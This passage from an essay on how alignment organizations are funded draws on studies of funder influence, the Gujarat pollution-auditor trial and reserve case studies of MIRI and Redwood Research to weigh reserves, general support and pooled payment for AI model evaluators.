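The gift also made some recipients more selective about other money. Since receiving it, 10% had turned down at least one grant because it did not fit their values and strategy, 4% had turned one down because it was restricted, and 29% were looking for funding that fitted them better. Respondents could choose several answers, so these groups may overlap. The 4% figure is low given that the typical gift was worth nine months of spending, which suggests that even well-funded nonprofits rarely refuse restricted money, although some may not have received an offer they wanted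 to refuse.

CEP also asked whether the gifts had driven other funders away. Half of the leaders found fundraising easier afterwards and 13% found it harder. Roughly 70% believed they had lost no funders because of the gift, while 7% said a funder had told them it was leaving for that reason. In a separate survey of 243 foundation leaders, 16% said a gift from Scott would make them less likely to support an organization. The gifts probably did displace some other funding, but for most recipients they seem to have attracted other funders more than they deterred them.

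Recipients' income also did not collapse in the first two years. CEP compared their tax filings with those of other nonprofits that had similar budgets, fields and kinds of revenue. Two years after the gift, the median recipient had almost $5 million more in annual revenue than the median comparison organization, and enough liquid, unrestricted reserves to cover twice as many months of expenses. The median recipient's expenses had grown by nearly 50%, compared with about 25% in the comparison group, without adjusting for inflation.

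These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the gift. Scott's team looked for stable finances, a record of several years and experienced leaders, so the recipients might have done better than similar-looking nonprofits even without the gift. Only 512 recipients had filed accounts for the second year after the gift, compared with 1,074 for the year they received it.

It was also too early to know whether recipients would face a financial cliff, because most still had money left. In the survey, 7% expected a lot of difficulty covering the continuing costs of what they had started with the gift, 21% expected some, and 12% were unsure. Foundation leaders were more worried, and 62% named a possible cliff as one of the main drawbacks of Scott's approach. They knew less about the recipients' finances than the recipients did, but the recipients had more reason to sound confident.

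The leaders' answers may be somewhat too favourable, because people who have received $5 million from a donor who might give again have a reason to report that it went well. CEP checked whether size or location affected who replied, but could not check whether organizations that had trouble with the gift were less likely to reply. CEP had itself received $10 million from Scott, though it paid for the research with other donors' money.

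### An organization of 10 to 100 researchers

At $250,000 a person, an alignment organization with 10 to 100 people costs between $2.5 million and $25 million a year. Most organizations in that range are too small for Foster and Fine's main finding to apply. In earlier research on youth services and environmental advocacy, Bridgespan found that small nonprofits usually had diverse funding, much of it from foundations. Youth services nonprofits diversified further until they reached about $3 million, and environmental advocacy nonprofits until they reached about $10 million. Above those sizes, they relied increasingly on one type of funder. Growing large might therefore push an alignment organization toward the type of funder that can cover its budget, which in this field could mean a very large donor, a government or an AI company.

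A smaller organization can spread its risk as the large ones do, by finding several funders of a type it already knows how to deal with. For most alignment organizations, that means more foundations and individual donors. This avoids the cost of setting up a contracts office, which can be considerable. Help USA, a housing nonprofit in Foster and Fine's study, had more than 30 finance staff to apply for and manage complicated government contracts. However, a new grantmaker adds little protection if its money comes from a donor the organization already depends on.

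The surveys of Scott's recipients also suggest that a large unrestricted gift gives an organization more time to change direction if it saves the money. Suppose an organization that spends $6 million a year has no reserves and receives a gift of the typical 77% of its budget, or $4.6 million. If it saves the whole gift and later loses 60% of its income by changing its agenda, the gift covers the shortfall for about 15 months. If it instead spends half of the gift on the old agenda and hires people who add $600,000 a year to its costs, the rest lasts less than seven months, though the new staff may do excellent research.

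## What trials and observational studies of paid research found

Tax filings show who paid a nonprofit, but not what its staff worked on. Studies of individual researchers offer more direct evidence about changes in research direction, because anyone can compare what a scientist published before and after the money arrived. A payer can affect the topics, the findings, or both. Suppose an AI company hires an alignment organization to test its chatbot for dangerous advice. If the organization drops a theory project to make room for the contract, the payer has changed what it studies, even if it reports the test results honestly. If the organization softens its report on the chatbot, the payer has changed what it reports. A team that chose its own question can also shade its findings to please a donor.

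Most of the evidence concerns university scientists, many of them in medicine. They often have tenure, and their universities usually pay part of their salaries. Staff at alignment organizations rarely have either protection, so a payer might influence them more.

### Effects on what researchers study

The best evidence on flexible funding comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded in two ways. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, appointed scientists for five years at a time, tolerated early failure and let them change projects. Scientists whose appointments were not renewed kept some funding for two more years, which gave them time to find other money without closing their laboratories. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, mostly funded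 projects that scientists had described in advance, reviewed them sooner and was less forgiving at renewal.

The study followed 73 HHMI scientists and 393 others who had won prestigious awards early in their careers. Azoulay and his coauthors weighted the second group to resemble the first as it was before the appointments, then compared how each group's output changed. They estimated that HHMI's support led scientists to publish 39% more papers, and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They estimated that it also led to 35% more flops, meaning papers that drew fewer citations than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. The keywords of the HHMI scientists' papers also changed more, which suggests that these scientists moved to new topics.

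HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, and its selectors may have picked people who were already about to try something new. Weighting can correct for differences in past publications but not for this. The extra flops are some evidence against this explanation, since a charity that picked rising stars would not expect them to fail more often. HHMI also offered freedom, a long horizon, prestige and a lot of money together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

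General support for several years is the closest equivalent in alignment to HHMI's appointments, but it may do less. Economists asked a nationally representative sample of US professors how hypothetical grants would change their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not untenured ones, and the effects were small. People without job security may need a promise from their employer as well as long grants. An alignment organization with enough reserves could guarantee salaries for a year after any change of research agenda.

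Other studies looked at funding restricted to particular topics. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topics. NIH regularly issues calls for proposals on particular diseases or methods. Myers measured how far each call was from scientists' own work by comparing its wording with their earlier abstracts, and then looked at who applied. If scientists apply to a distant call only when it offers more money, the extra amount shows how much they dislike changing topics.

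Scientists strongly dislike changing research direction. In LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers put the price of a 30% change at about $4 million, more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant. The abstract of his 2018 draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), instead gave the price of a move of one standard deviation, which he called a qualitatively small difference, as an extra $1 million a year, or four times the usual funding. Changes of 30% are still common in his data, but presumably many of the scientists who made them had other reasons to move, such as a new collaborator or boredom with the old topic.

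These prices depend on a model of why scientists apply for grants. A scientist might skip a call for proposals far from her own work because she expects specialists to beat her. To the extent that the model leaves this out, the estimated cost of changing topics includes the effect of her pessimism. The measure of distance between topics also relies on shared vocabulary, and two laboratories can use the same words for quite different work.

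If switching is this expensive, a funder that prefers certain topics will mostly get research on them by choosing teams that already do it. Such a team may feel no pressure until it wants to change. High switching costs also make it harder for a team to change for its own reasons, even if every funder approves. I expect the costs to be lower in alignment than in biology, because rented processors can be used for almost any experiment, unlike a mouse colony, but I can't confirm that from Myers's data.

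However, Myers found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants were more productive, and that their higher productivity may more than make up for the extra cost of attracting them.

Working for a demanding payer can also make that payer harder to leave. *The effect of government contracting on academic research* (Goldfarb, 2008) followed 221 academics whom NASA had funded through an aerospace engineering program. NASA wanted knowledge it could use, which was not always what academic journals valued, and researchers who stayed with the program did worse by academic standards. In an earlier version, Goldfarb (2001) suggested that this loss of reputation drives researchers to look for less restrictive money.

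It is hard to tell which came first, because researchers whose academic careers were already fading had fewer alternatives to NASA and so more reason to stay. But the mechanism is plausible for alignment organizations, particularly those whose contracts prevent them from publishing. An organization that spends three years on confidential tests has little to show another grantmaker when it wants to leave. Being able to publish its methods would greatly reduce this problem.

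### When companies pay

Companies tend to fund questions whose answers they can sell. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) searched three databases and found 36 studies of corporate influence on how researchers choose and frame their questions. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor, and showed that companies favour research on products, processes and activities with commercial uses. For example, Fabbri said in Research Career's article on the review, *Research risked by corporate distortion*, that food companies typically fund research on single nutrients instead of whole diets. A company can add a nutrient to a manufactured product and advertise it, but this is harder to do with a diet.

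A comparison of topics cannot show whether the money changed anyone's mind, because a food company may choose to fund scientists who already study vitamins. The other 17 studies used companies' internal documents, which give better evidence of intent. They describe companies trying to reshape whole fields by funding topics that would help them in court or in policy debates. But these documents often became public through lawsuits, so they come disproportionately from industries that behaved badly.

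Funders can change a field by choosing whom to fund, even if no scientist changes topic. If a company doubles the number of people studying vitamins, the field will publish more about vitamins. In alignment, an AI company could have the same effect by funding tests of present-day chatbots but not theory about much more capable systems. The field would then have fewer theorists than a neutral funder would have paid for, even though each evaluator might be doing the work it wants to do.

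Babina and colleagues (2023), in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, came closer to measuring what happens to the same researcher when the funder changes. They linked grant records from 22 US universities to patents, publications and careers, then looked for sudden, temporary cuts in narrow federal research programs. Congress often changes these programs' budgets for reasons unrelated to any one professor's work, so a cut can reasonably be treated as a natural experiment.

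Researchers whose programs lost money got more private funding, which replaced part of the loss. They published less, and the papers they would otherwise have published tended to be the more basic and better ones. They patented more, but the additional patents tended to be of lower quality and more often belonged to companies. They also founded fewer high-tech startups. Although the cuts were temporary, the effects on individual researchers lasted.

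Researchers in this study had less money in total as well as money from a different source, so the smaller total may explain some of the lost publications. Companies commonly claim rights to the results in their contracts with universities, which supports the study's interpretation that ownership matters too. For an alignment organization, a company contract that lets it publish everything should have less effect on its later choices than one that gives the company ownership of its methods. Patents matter less in alignment, where a confidentiality clause is a more likely restriction. Replacing company money with public money wouldn't remove every restriction, because public funders have their own priorities.

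AI companies are already important funders of academic computer science. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) found that at four prominent universities, more than half of the computer science faculty whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. According to VentureBeat's *What big tech and big tobacco research funding have in common*, they also found that a leading conference on fairness and accountability in AI had received such sponsorship every year. They compared this with the tobacco industry's funding of research that helped it dispute the harms of smoking, and argued that companies in both industries use money to improve their reputation, influence universities, steer scientists' questions and find sympathetic academics. One of their proposals was to separate AI ethics from computer science, much as bioethics is separate from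 medicine.

The title of Williams's interview with Mohamed Abdalla, *The paper has been very divisive* (2021), indicates that the comparison divided readers. There are good reasons to object to it. Tobacco companies wanted scientists to cast doubt on one well-supported fact about a product that kills its users, whereas technology companies pay for a wide range of technical work, including some that exposes faults in their own systems. Investigators could also read tobacco companies' internal plans, while a list of grants shows only who received money. The most successful professors attract money from all kinds of funders, so a high share of them would have company funding even if companies had no influence on their work.

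These objections weaken the claim about companies' motives more than the claim about research topics. A company can shape a field by continuing to fund the questions it finds useful, as food companies do with vitamins, even if it has no plan to mislead the public. But the Abdallas' figures cannot show how large that effect is, because they do not include what the same professors would have studied with other funding.

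### Effects on what researchers report

Medicine has the most evidence on whether funders change findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), published by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would.

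A company might get better results because it pays for trials only of products it expects to work, which would be harmless. It might also compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's, in which case honest researchers could produce favourable results, or it might leave disappointing trials unpublished. The reviewers checked for the usual signs of poor method, such as flawed randomization, and these did not explain the difference.

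They also found, across six papers, that the written conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often than those of other studies did (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). This is harder to explain by better products, because a good drug would improve a study's results but wouldn't lead researchers to describe them inaccurately. However, six papers is a small number, and the upper end of the interval is close to 1.

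This evidence applies best to an AI company that pays for a test of its own model. The company may choose which version to submit, how long the test lasts and which dangers to look for, so even an accurate report can mislead if the test was easy. The evidence applies less well to philanthropic grants. A foundation that believes AI is dangerous might welcome alarming results, but it has no product whose sales depend on them.

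Comparisons are stronger when two payers buy a judgement of the same thing, as happens with credit ratings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose. The strongest evidence comes from assigning the payer at random. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which cites the ratings study, reports a trial that did this with environmental auditors in India.

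### The auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Plants in the trial had to hire a certified private firm to do it. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and wastewater pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

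The court had set rules to limit conflicts of interest. An audit team needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Still, plants, auditors and regulators all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably inventing readings instead of taking them.

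The trial covered 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 under the old system and put 233 under a new one with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
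4. In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Toward the end of the second year, the same colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Those results did not go to the regulator or affect anyone's pay. They allowed the researchers to compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the pipes and chimneys under both systems:

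| | Plant chose and paid | Pool paid |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
| Re-check readings within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 29 | 5 |
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The percentages in the first two rows are approximate because they combine several of the study's estimates. Under the old system, auditors reported far too many readings within the limit, and they clustered their dust readings between 75% and 100% of it. Invented readings in that range would comply with the limit without looking suspiciously clean. The new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, but some false reporting continued, as the last two rows show.

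Many plants in both groups filed no audit in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison. When the researchers reweighted the data to allow for this, the estimated reduction in false reports went from 23 percentage points to 19, which is still large.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The researchers compared each of these firms with itself across the trial and found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance when the pool paid, so the new system did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors. The distance between each reading and its re-check also differed within firms, but that difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

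Plants polluted less when audit reports were more honest. About six months after the last audits, surveyors found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. Most of the difference was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system raise this estimate, and capping their readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

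Pollution could fall without much change in compliance because the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, and many of them remained over the limit. These plants also faced the greatest risk of penalties if their pollution was reported accurately. The regulator issued a closure warning or cut off power in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, compared with more than 70% where the reading was above ten times the limit.

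The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed, but two results offer some evidence. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that auditors had still been under-reporting it. Auditors whose work had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at plants that paid them directly. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable, and without re-checks an auditor can take the fixed fee and make up the numbers.

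A tentative estimate put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the auditors might learn to collude with the people checking them.

### A central pool for testing AI models

An evaluator that depends on contracts with AI companies has a similar incentive to a Gujarat auditor. Suppose one company pays it $1 million a year and could renew for three more years. If a harsh report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%, publishing it would cost the evaluator $900,000 on average. If companies instead paid into a pool, and someone else chose the evaluator and set the fee, the harsh report would cost it nothing. Organizations can also protect themselves by setting their own limits on company money, as Epoch AI and METR, which measures what AI models can do, have done.

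The trial's result about direct payment should carry over fairly well to AI evaluators. Nothing about it is specific to pollution, and the ratings study supports it with evidence from a very different market. An evaluator that cares about AI risk might resist the incentive better than an audit firm that works only for money. But even such an evaluator can convince itself that one gentle report will preserve the access it needs to do good later.

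Re-checks are harder to apply to AI evaluations than to pollution readings, which a second laboratory can repeat at the same pipe. Two competent teams can get different results from the same AI model because one used better prompts or spent longer looking. A re-check could catch an evaluator that never ran a test, but it would have more trouble identifying one that ran the test half-heartedly. Paying evaluators for agreeing with the re-checker would also discourage new methods, since a danger that only a new method found would at first look like an error.

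Assigning evaluators to companies is difficult because an evaluator needs time to learn how a company's systems work, and only a few evaluators may be able to do a given test. Duflo and her coauthors suggest assigning auditors for longer periods where learning about a client takes a lot of work. Even if a pool controls the money, a company that dislikes its assigned evaluator could give it less access to the model, unless the pool's rules set a minimum.

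A pool also needs someone who will act on the reports. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, and pollution fell most where that threat was most credible. If an AI company can ignore a bad evaluation without consequence, paying the evaluator differently may make the report more accurate without changing the model.

A pool removes the reason to please a particular company, but it still pays only for testing, which is a more basic limitation for an alignment organization that wants to change direction. An organization that relied entirely on the pool would lose all its income if it decided that the tests were measuring the wrong things. It could spend any profit on other research, but a fee set the way Gujarat's was would not leave much. The margin there was about 5,000 rupees out of 45,000, or 11%. At that rate, $2 million a year of testing would leave about $220,000, less than the cost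 of one researcher at $250,000 a year.

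## Case reports on reserves and general support

An organization with savings can change direction without first persuading anyone to pay for it. The best-documented example in alignment is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. For most of its history, MIRI did technical research on how to build AI far smarter than people without causing a catastrophe. In 2023 it began moving to public communication and AI governance, and it paid for much of the change from savings. Redwood Research changed its agenda at about the same time but relied mostly on grants from one funder, so savings are not the only way to fund a change of direction.

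Neither case has a comparison group like the one in the Gujarat trial. A single case can show that something is possible, and dated announcements can show whether the money arrived before or after the decision, but they can't show how often reserves make a difference or what the same leaders would have done with less money. The sample is also skewed, because organizations rarely announce changes they were too worried about money to make.

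### How MIRI paid for its change of agenda

MIRI spent about $1.9 million in 2017. That October, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million in general support for it over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains that a respected machine learning researcher had reviewed one of MIRI's results very positively. Open Philanthropy therefore found it more plausible that the research would turn out to be extremely valuable, although on balance it remained skeptical of MIRI's agenda.

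According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the increase depended on MIRI raising the other half of its budget elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided paying more than half, so that a recipient's funding wouldn't become "fragile". But a matching condition can also make one funder give less when others leave. If MIRI had changed its agenda and lost other donors as a result, it might have lost some of Open Philanthropy's money too, even if Open Philanthropy had liked the change.

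That December, MIRI (2017) raised its target runway from 12 months to 18 because it was growing, and its fundraiser passed the highest of its three goals, $1.25 million. It also announced that it was starting new research directions alongside its existing agenda and hiring software engineers for them. MIRI had wanted to do this since 2015 but waited until it could support a larger team. The grant was based partly on a result from the existing agenda, but two months later MIRI was recruiting for different work.

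Open Philanthropy does not seem to have minded. It gave MIRI another $2.65 million of general support over two years in 2019, and a further $7.7 million over two years in 2020. MIRI (2020) calculated that Open Philanthropy was then providing about 60% of MIRI's predicted budget, more than Open Philanthropy's usual limit. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) confirms that its $6.2 million share of the 2020 grant was also general support.

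In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), the leaders who had started the new directions reported limited progress and said they were turning to look for more promising paths. Executive director Nate Soares wrote that the directions had "largely failed" (quoted in MIRI, 2020). MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was scaling them back. MIRI had no replacement yet, but it described its funding as good and skipped its winter fundraiser.

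The largest gifts came five months later. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports that an anonymous cryptocurrency investor donated tokens that MIRI sold for $15,592,829. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave ether worth $4,378,159. MIRI had already given up on the 2017 directions by then, so these gifts can't explain that decision. When it made the decision, it could count on a year of Open Philanthropy's two-year grant and on its existing savings. The gifts do help explain why it could afford to take its time afterwards.

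The anonymous donor restricted when MIRI could spend the money but, as far as the announcement shows, not what it could spend it on. MIRI could use at most $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025. That limit kept MIRI from spending the whole gift on rapid expansion and left some money for whatever it decided to do later. In 2022, the year it spent least, $2.5 million covered 46% of its costs. However, MIRI couldn't have drawn on the rest of the gift in an emergency.

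MIRI (2024) reports that it spent between $5.4 million (in 2022) and $7.7 million (in 2020) a year from 2019 to 2023, and projected spending of $5.6 million for 2024. Its total spending for 2021–2024 was therefore between about $22 million and $26 million. The two large gifts and the last year of Open Philanthropy's grant come to roughly the same amount, about $24 million. MIRI still expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves, which must have come from earlier savings, smaller donations and investment gains as well as the unspent part of the large gifts.

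MIRI had $16 million in reserves and expected to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025. With all its income gone (s = 100%), the runway formula R/(sC) gives 27 to 30 months. MIRI's own estimate was "just over two years", presumably because it expected to keep growing. If it cut spending to its 2022 level of $5.4 million, the same reserves would last almost three years.

MIRI began scaling back its technical research in late 2020 but didn't begin its pivot to policy and outreach until 2023, more than two years later. It then spent much of 2024 hiring and training people for the new work. A reader of MIRI's strategy update (2024) had asked whether staff recruited for technical skill and optimism about solving alignment could make that switch. MIRI largely addressed this by building new teams, which need funding before they produce anything.

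At the end of 2024, MIRI still didn't know how much income it would lose by shifting to communications and policy. It had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019, when it set out to raise $1 million, and it didn't know how many of its supporters from that time would fund the new work. Its leaders thought the new strategy might be easier to fund, because more people had heard of AI extinction risk and the argument was less technical. They also thought it might be harder, in which case they would have to cut back drastically. They asked for donations partly to find out, but the first full test was the fundraiser MIRI opened in December 2025. Because it had reserves, MIRI had been able to put off finding out for four years.

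The case is weaker as evidence that MIRI needed savings to escape a funder's preferences. Open Philanthropy had doubted MIRI's technical research from the start, so it might not have objected when MIRI gave that research up. It might have objected more to the new strategy of asking governments to suspend frontier AI research, but MIRI did not have to ask it for a grant to begin. MIRI's leaders were also unusually willing to say in public that their own work had failed, so they might have changed direction with only six months of savings, though they would have had to find a new plan much faster.

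### Redwood Research and its main funder

Redwood's main funder was Open Philanthropy. By July 2022, according to a page on the EA Forum, Redwood had received over $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. All four of the Open Philanthropy grants were for general support. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended another $10.7 million of general support over 18 months, and in 2023 it added $5.3 million on the same terms.

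Redwood changed direction during those 18 months. Buck Shlegeris, a co-founder, and Ryan Greenblatt, who joined in late 2021, describe the change in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Redwood began by trying to make AI models robust against attack, then added interpretability. Around December 2022, with about 14 months left on the August 2022 grant, its leaders concluded that interpretability was much less promising than they had thought. They spent the first half of 2023 trying other ideas, then moved to AI control and published their first paper on it late that year. The grant's terms did not tie Redwood to any project.

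It is less clear whether Redwood consulted its funder. Shlegeris traces the new agenda to a meeting with Ajeya Cotra, who asked what he and Greenblatt would do if they had to align powerful AI systems immediately. Greenblatt then worked on the question for weeks, and it became his full-time job. Cotra was on Open Philanthropy's staff for years, but Shlegeris doesn't say that she was speaking for the funder. Neither man mentions asking for permission when telling the story. The funder may have influenced the new agenda through Cotra's question without having to approve it.

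General support was therefore legally enough for Redwood to change direction, and its funding continued. The 2023 grant was half the size of the previous one, but Redwood had also shrunk, so the smaller grant doesn't show disapproval. Redwood had about 20 people, including interns, in mid-2022, four full-time staff by the time it wrote the control paper, and later only Shlegeris and Greenblatt. Some people left because they preferred interpretability, others because the robustness project was going badly. Cutting staff makes money last longer, but it's a damaging way to free an organization from its old agenda. Shlegeris now thinks Redwood should have worked out what it wanted to do before hiring so many people.

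Redwood's leaders also seriously considered closing it and going to work at AI companies. This may have given them more freedom than their finances alone would have, because a funder has less power over people who are willing to shut their organization down. Some of the risk fell on employees, who were told when they asked that their jobs weren't secure at all.

Redwood moved to control, which turned out to be one of Open Philanthropy's favourite topics, though nobody could have been sure of that in early 2023. A move away from something the funder liked would have been a tougher test. An organization whose new agenda the funder disliked might have found renewal much harder, and we can't tell from Redwood's history how much harder.

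Shlegeris still worried about money in mid-2025, when Redwood had grown back to 12 full-time staff. He was considering a $1 million dataset, which would have used a substantial part of Redwood's money. He feared spending that much on something Redwood could have had for $500,000, even if the dataset was worth far more than $1 million to the funder. His friends at Open Philanthropy thought he should feel more confident of future funding, but he didn't. Greenblatt was more inclined to spend the money and save time. Dependence on a funder made Redwood hesitate over an expensive gamble within its agenda, although it had not stopped Redwood from changing its agenda two years earlier.

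Good Ventures also lists a later $1.1 million grant to Redwood, made through the 2025 call, for collaborations with outside researchers. That money is restricted, so it adds to Redwood's income without making it freer to change direction.

### How large a reserve

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing the worst outcomes from advanced AI, aims for 12 months of reserves, half of MIRI's target. The table below applies the runway formula, with its usual simplifications, to both targets and to the reserves MIRI had or expected to have.

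| Reserves | All income lost | 60% of income lost |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's forecast for the start of 2019, before fundraising | 9 months | 15 months |
| Center on Long-Term Risk's target; MIRI's before 2017 | 12 months | 20 months |
| MIRI's target from 2017 | 18 months | 30 months |
| MIRI's target in 2024 | 24 months | 40 months |
| MIRI's reserves at the end of 2024 | 27–30 months | 46–49 months |

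MIRI's search for a new strategy lasted a little over two years. With 12 months of reserves, MIRI would have run out of money before the search ended unless it had kept about half of its income. Redwood went from doubting interpretability to starting work on control in less than a year. An organization that already has a new agenda in mind can manage with a smaller reserve than one that only knows its old agenda has failed.

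A reserve target also makes growth more expensive. The Center on Long-Term Risk sought $400,000 to expand in 2026 and keep its 12 months of reserves. If it hired two researchers at $250,000 each, its yearly costs would rise by $500,000, and it would have to save another $500,000 to keep 12 months of reserves. Under a two-year target, it would have to save $1 million. An organization that expands without adding to its reserves becomes less able to change direction, because the same money covers less time.

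Few organizations can save two years of costs out of ordinary income. An organization that saved 10% of its budget each year would need 20 years. MIRI received almost $20 million from two donors in a single month, after writing in 2017 that it would be unwise to count on unpredictable windfalls. It built reserves by not spending the money at once, but other organizations can't plan on receiving a windfall. They could ask for a reserve contribution in each grant, or ask a large donor to release money over several years, as MIRI's did.

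An organization also has to be careful about what it counts as reserves. MIRI's reserve estimates for 2020 included an expected $600,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, another grantmaker, but the grant turned out to be $300,000. That was a small error for an organization of MIRI's size, but counting expected grants could seriously mislead an organization that was relying on a renewal from its dominant funder.

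### The price of not having to ask

An organization with a two-year reserve can also go two years without anyone outside checking its plans closely. Before Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI in 2017, it looked for an expert who could judge MIRI's technical work, and an organization living on its reserve can skip that sort of review.

Outside criticism can be valuable even when the critic has no plan to withdraw funding. Redwood made its first paper sound more successful than it was and published a correction after people complained. The complaint Shlegeris found most helpful came from "Holden", presumably Holden Karnofsky, who at the time helped run Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder. Redwood might have listened to him anyway, but his role gave it good reason to.

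The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, is an extreme example of independence from a donor. In 2021 the creators of the cryptocurrency SHIB sent Buterin a large amount of it as marketing. Its value on paper peaked at more than $1 billion. Buterin expected the price to collapse, so he sold what he could and divided the remaining tokens between the institute and another charity. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news, puts the donation at $500 million, although its value depends heavily on when the recipient sells.

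At the time, the institute had shown Buterin a plan that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks and work for peace. MEXC's *Vitalik clarified his relationship with the AI security organization FLI* (2026) and its other report say that by March 2026 he supported some of the institute's recent work but had concerns about its turn to large-scale political action. An annual donor could have reduced the next gift, but Buterin had already given the money, so he explained the disagreement in public. These reports are second-hand, and they don't establish whether the institute would have chosen different priorities if it had needed his money again. They do show that five years after the gift, the institute was pursuing priorities that worried one of its largest donors.

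Whether this is good depends on who is right about the priorities. A reserve protects a bad change of agenda as well as a good one, and it protects an organization that should change and doesn't. MIRI's leaders abandoned their main project when their funding was good, which is some evidence against the fear that well-funded organizations stop questioning themselves. A board that worries about complacency could commission an outside review every year or two and publish the result, which would restore some scrutiny without giving the reviewer control over the money.

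Savings can also discourage donors. In its 2017 fundraiser, MIRI told long-time supporters that its longer runway might make it a good year to consider other projects, although it still thought its own work was the best use of their money. Donors who want their money used soon would probably consider other projects even without being told. If they then give less, an extra dollar of savings adds less than a dollar to an organization's security. Few of MacKenzie Scott's recipients found fundraising harder after her gift, but they could present it as an endorsement by a famous donor. An organization can't do that with a reserve it has slowly built up from its own surpluses.

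An organization that skips fundraisers gradually loses touch with its donors. Some turn to other causes, and after five years without asking them for money, the organization doesn't know what they now think. MIRI was in that position in 2024. Continuing to run a small fundraiser each year would have taken some staff time, but it might have given MIRI a rough estimate of s before it needed one.

People who expect dangerous AI soon lose the most by holding money in reserve, and MIRI is among the organizations most convinced that time is short. In 2025, the second year of its two-year reserve target came to about $6.75 million, enough for 27 years of researcher time at $250,000 a year. If the next two years matter most, paying for that work in 2028 could be much less useful than paying for it now.

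However, MIRI might not have been able to buy the work sooner. It spent less than it expected in 2024, and most of the uncertainty in its 2025 budget came from how many people it could hire. An organization that can't find suitable staff gains little by spending its reserves faster. The objection applies more strongly to donors, who could have given the same money to another group that was ready to use it, and to organizations that could immediately spend their reserves on computing power, which requires no recruiting.

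### Where the reserves are invested

An organization that holds millions of dollars for years will want to invest them, and its investments can create a conflict of interest even if no donor or client asks for anything. Epoch AI discloses in *Funders* that it invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that gains on these stocks would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. If AI progress speeds up, AI companies will probably be worth more, and an organization that studies AI will have more to do and may have to pay more for staff and computing.

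But Epoch AI also publishes data and forecasts on AI progress, and its clients include investment firms. A report that made progress look faster could raise the value of the shares it holds. One nonprofit's report will seldom move a large chip company's share price by much, so the direct incentive is probably weak. The bigger risk may be to Epoch AI's credibility, because readers who disagree with an optimistic forecast can point to the shares. Its disclosure helps but omits the size of the holding, which readers would need to judge how much the conflict matters. Coefficient Giving avoids this conflict by giving such shares away by default.

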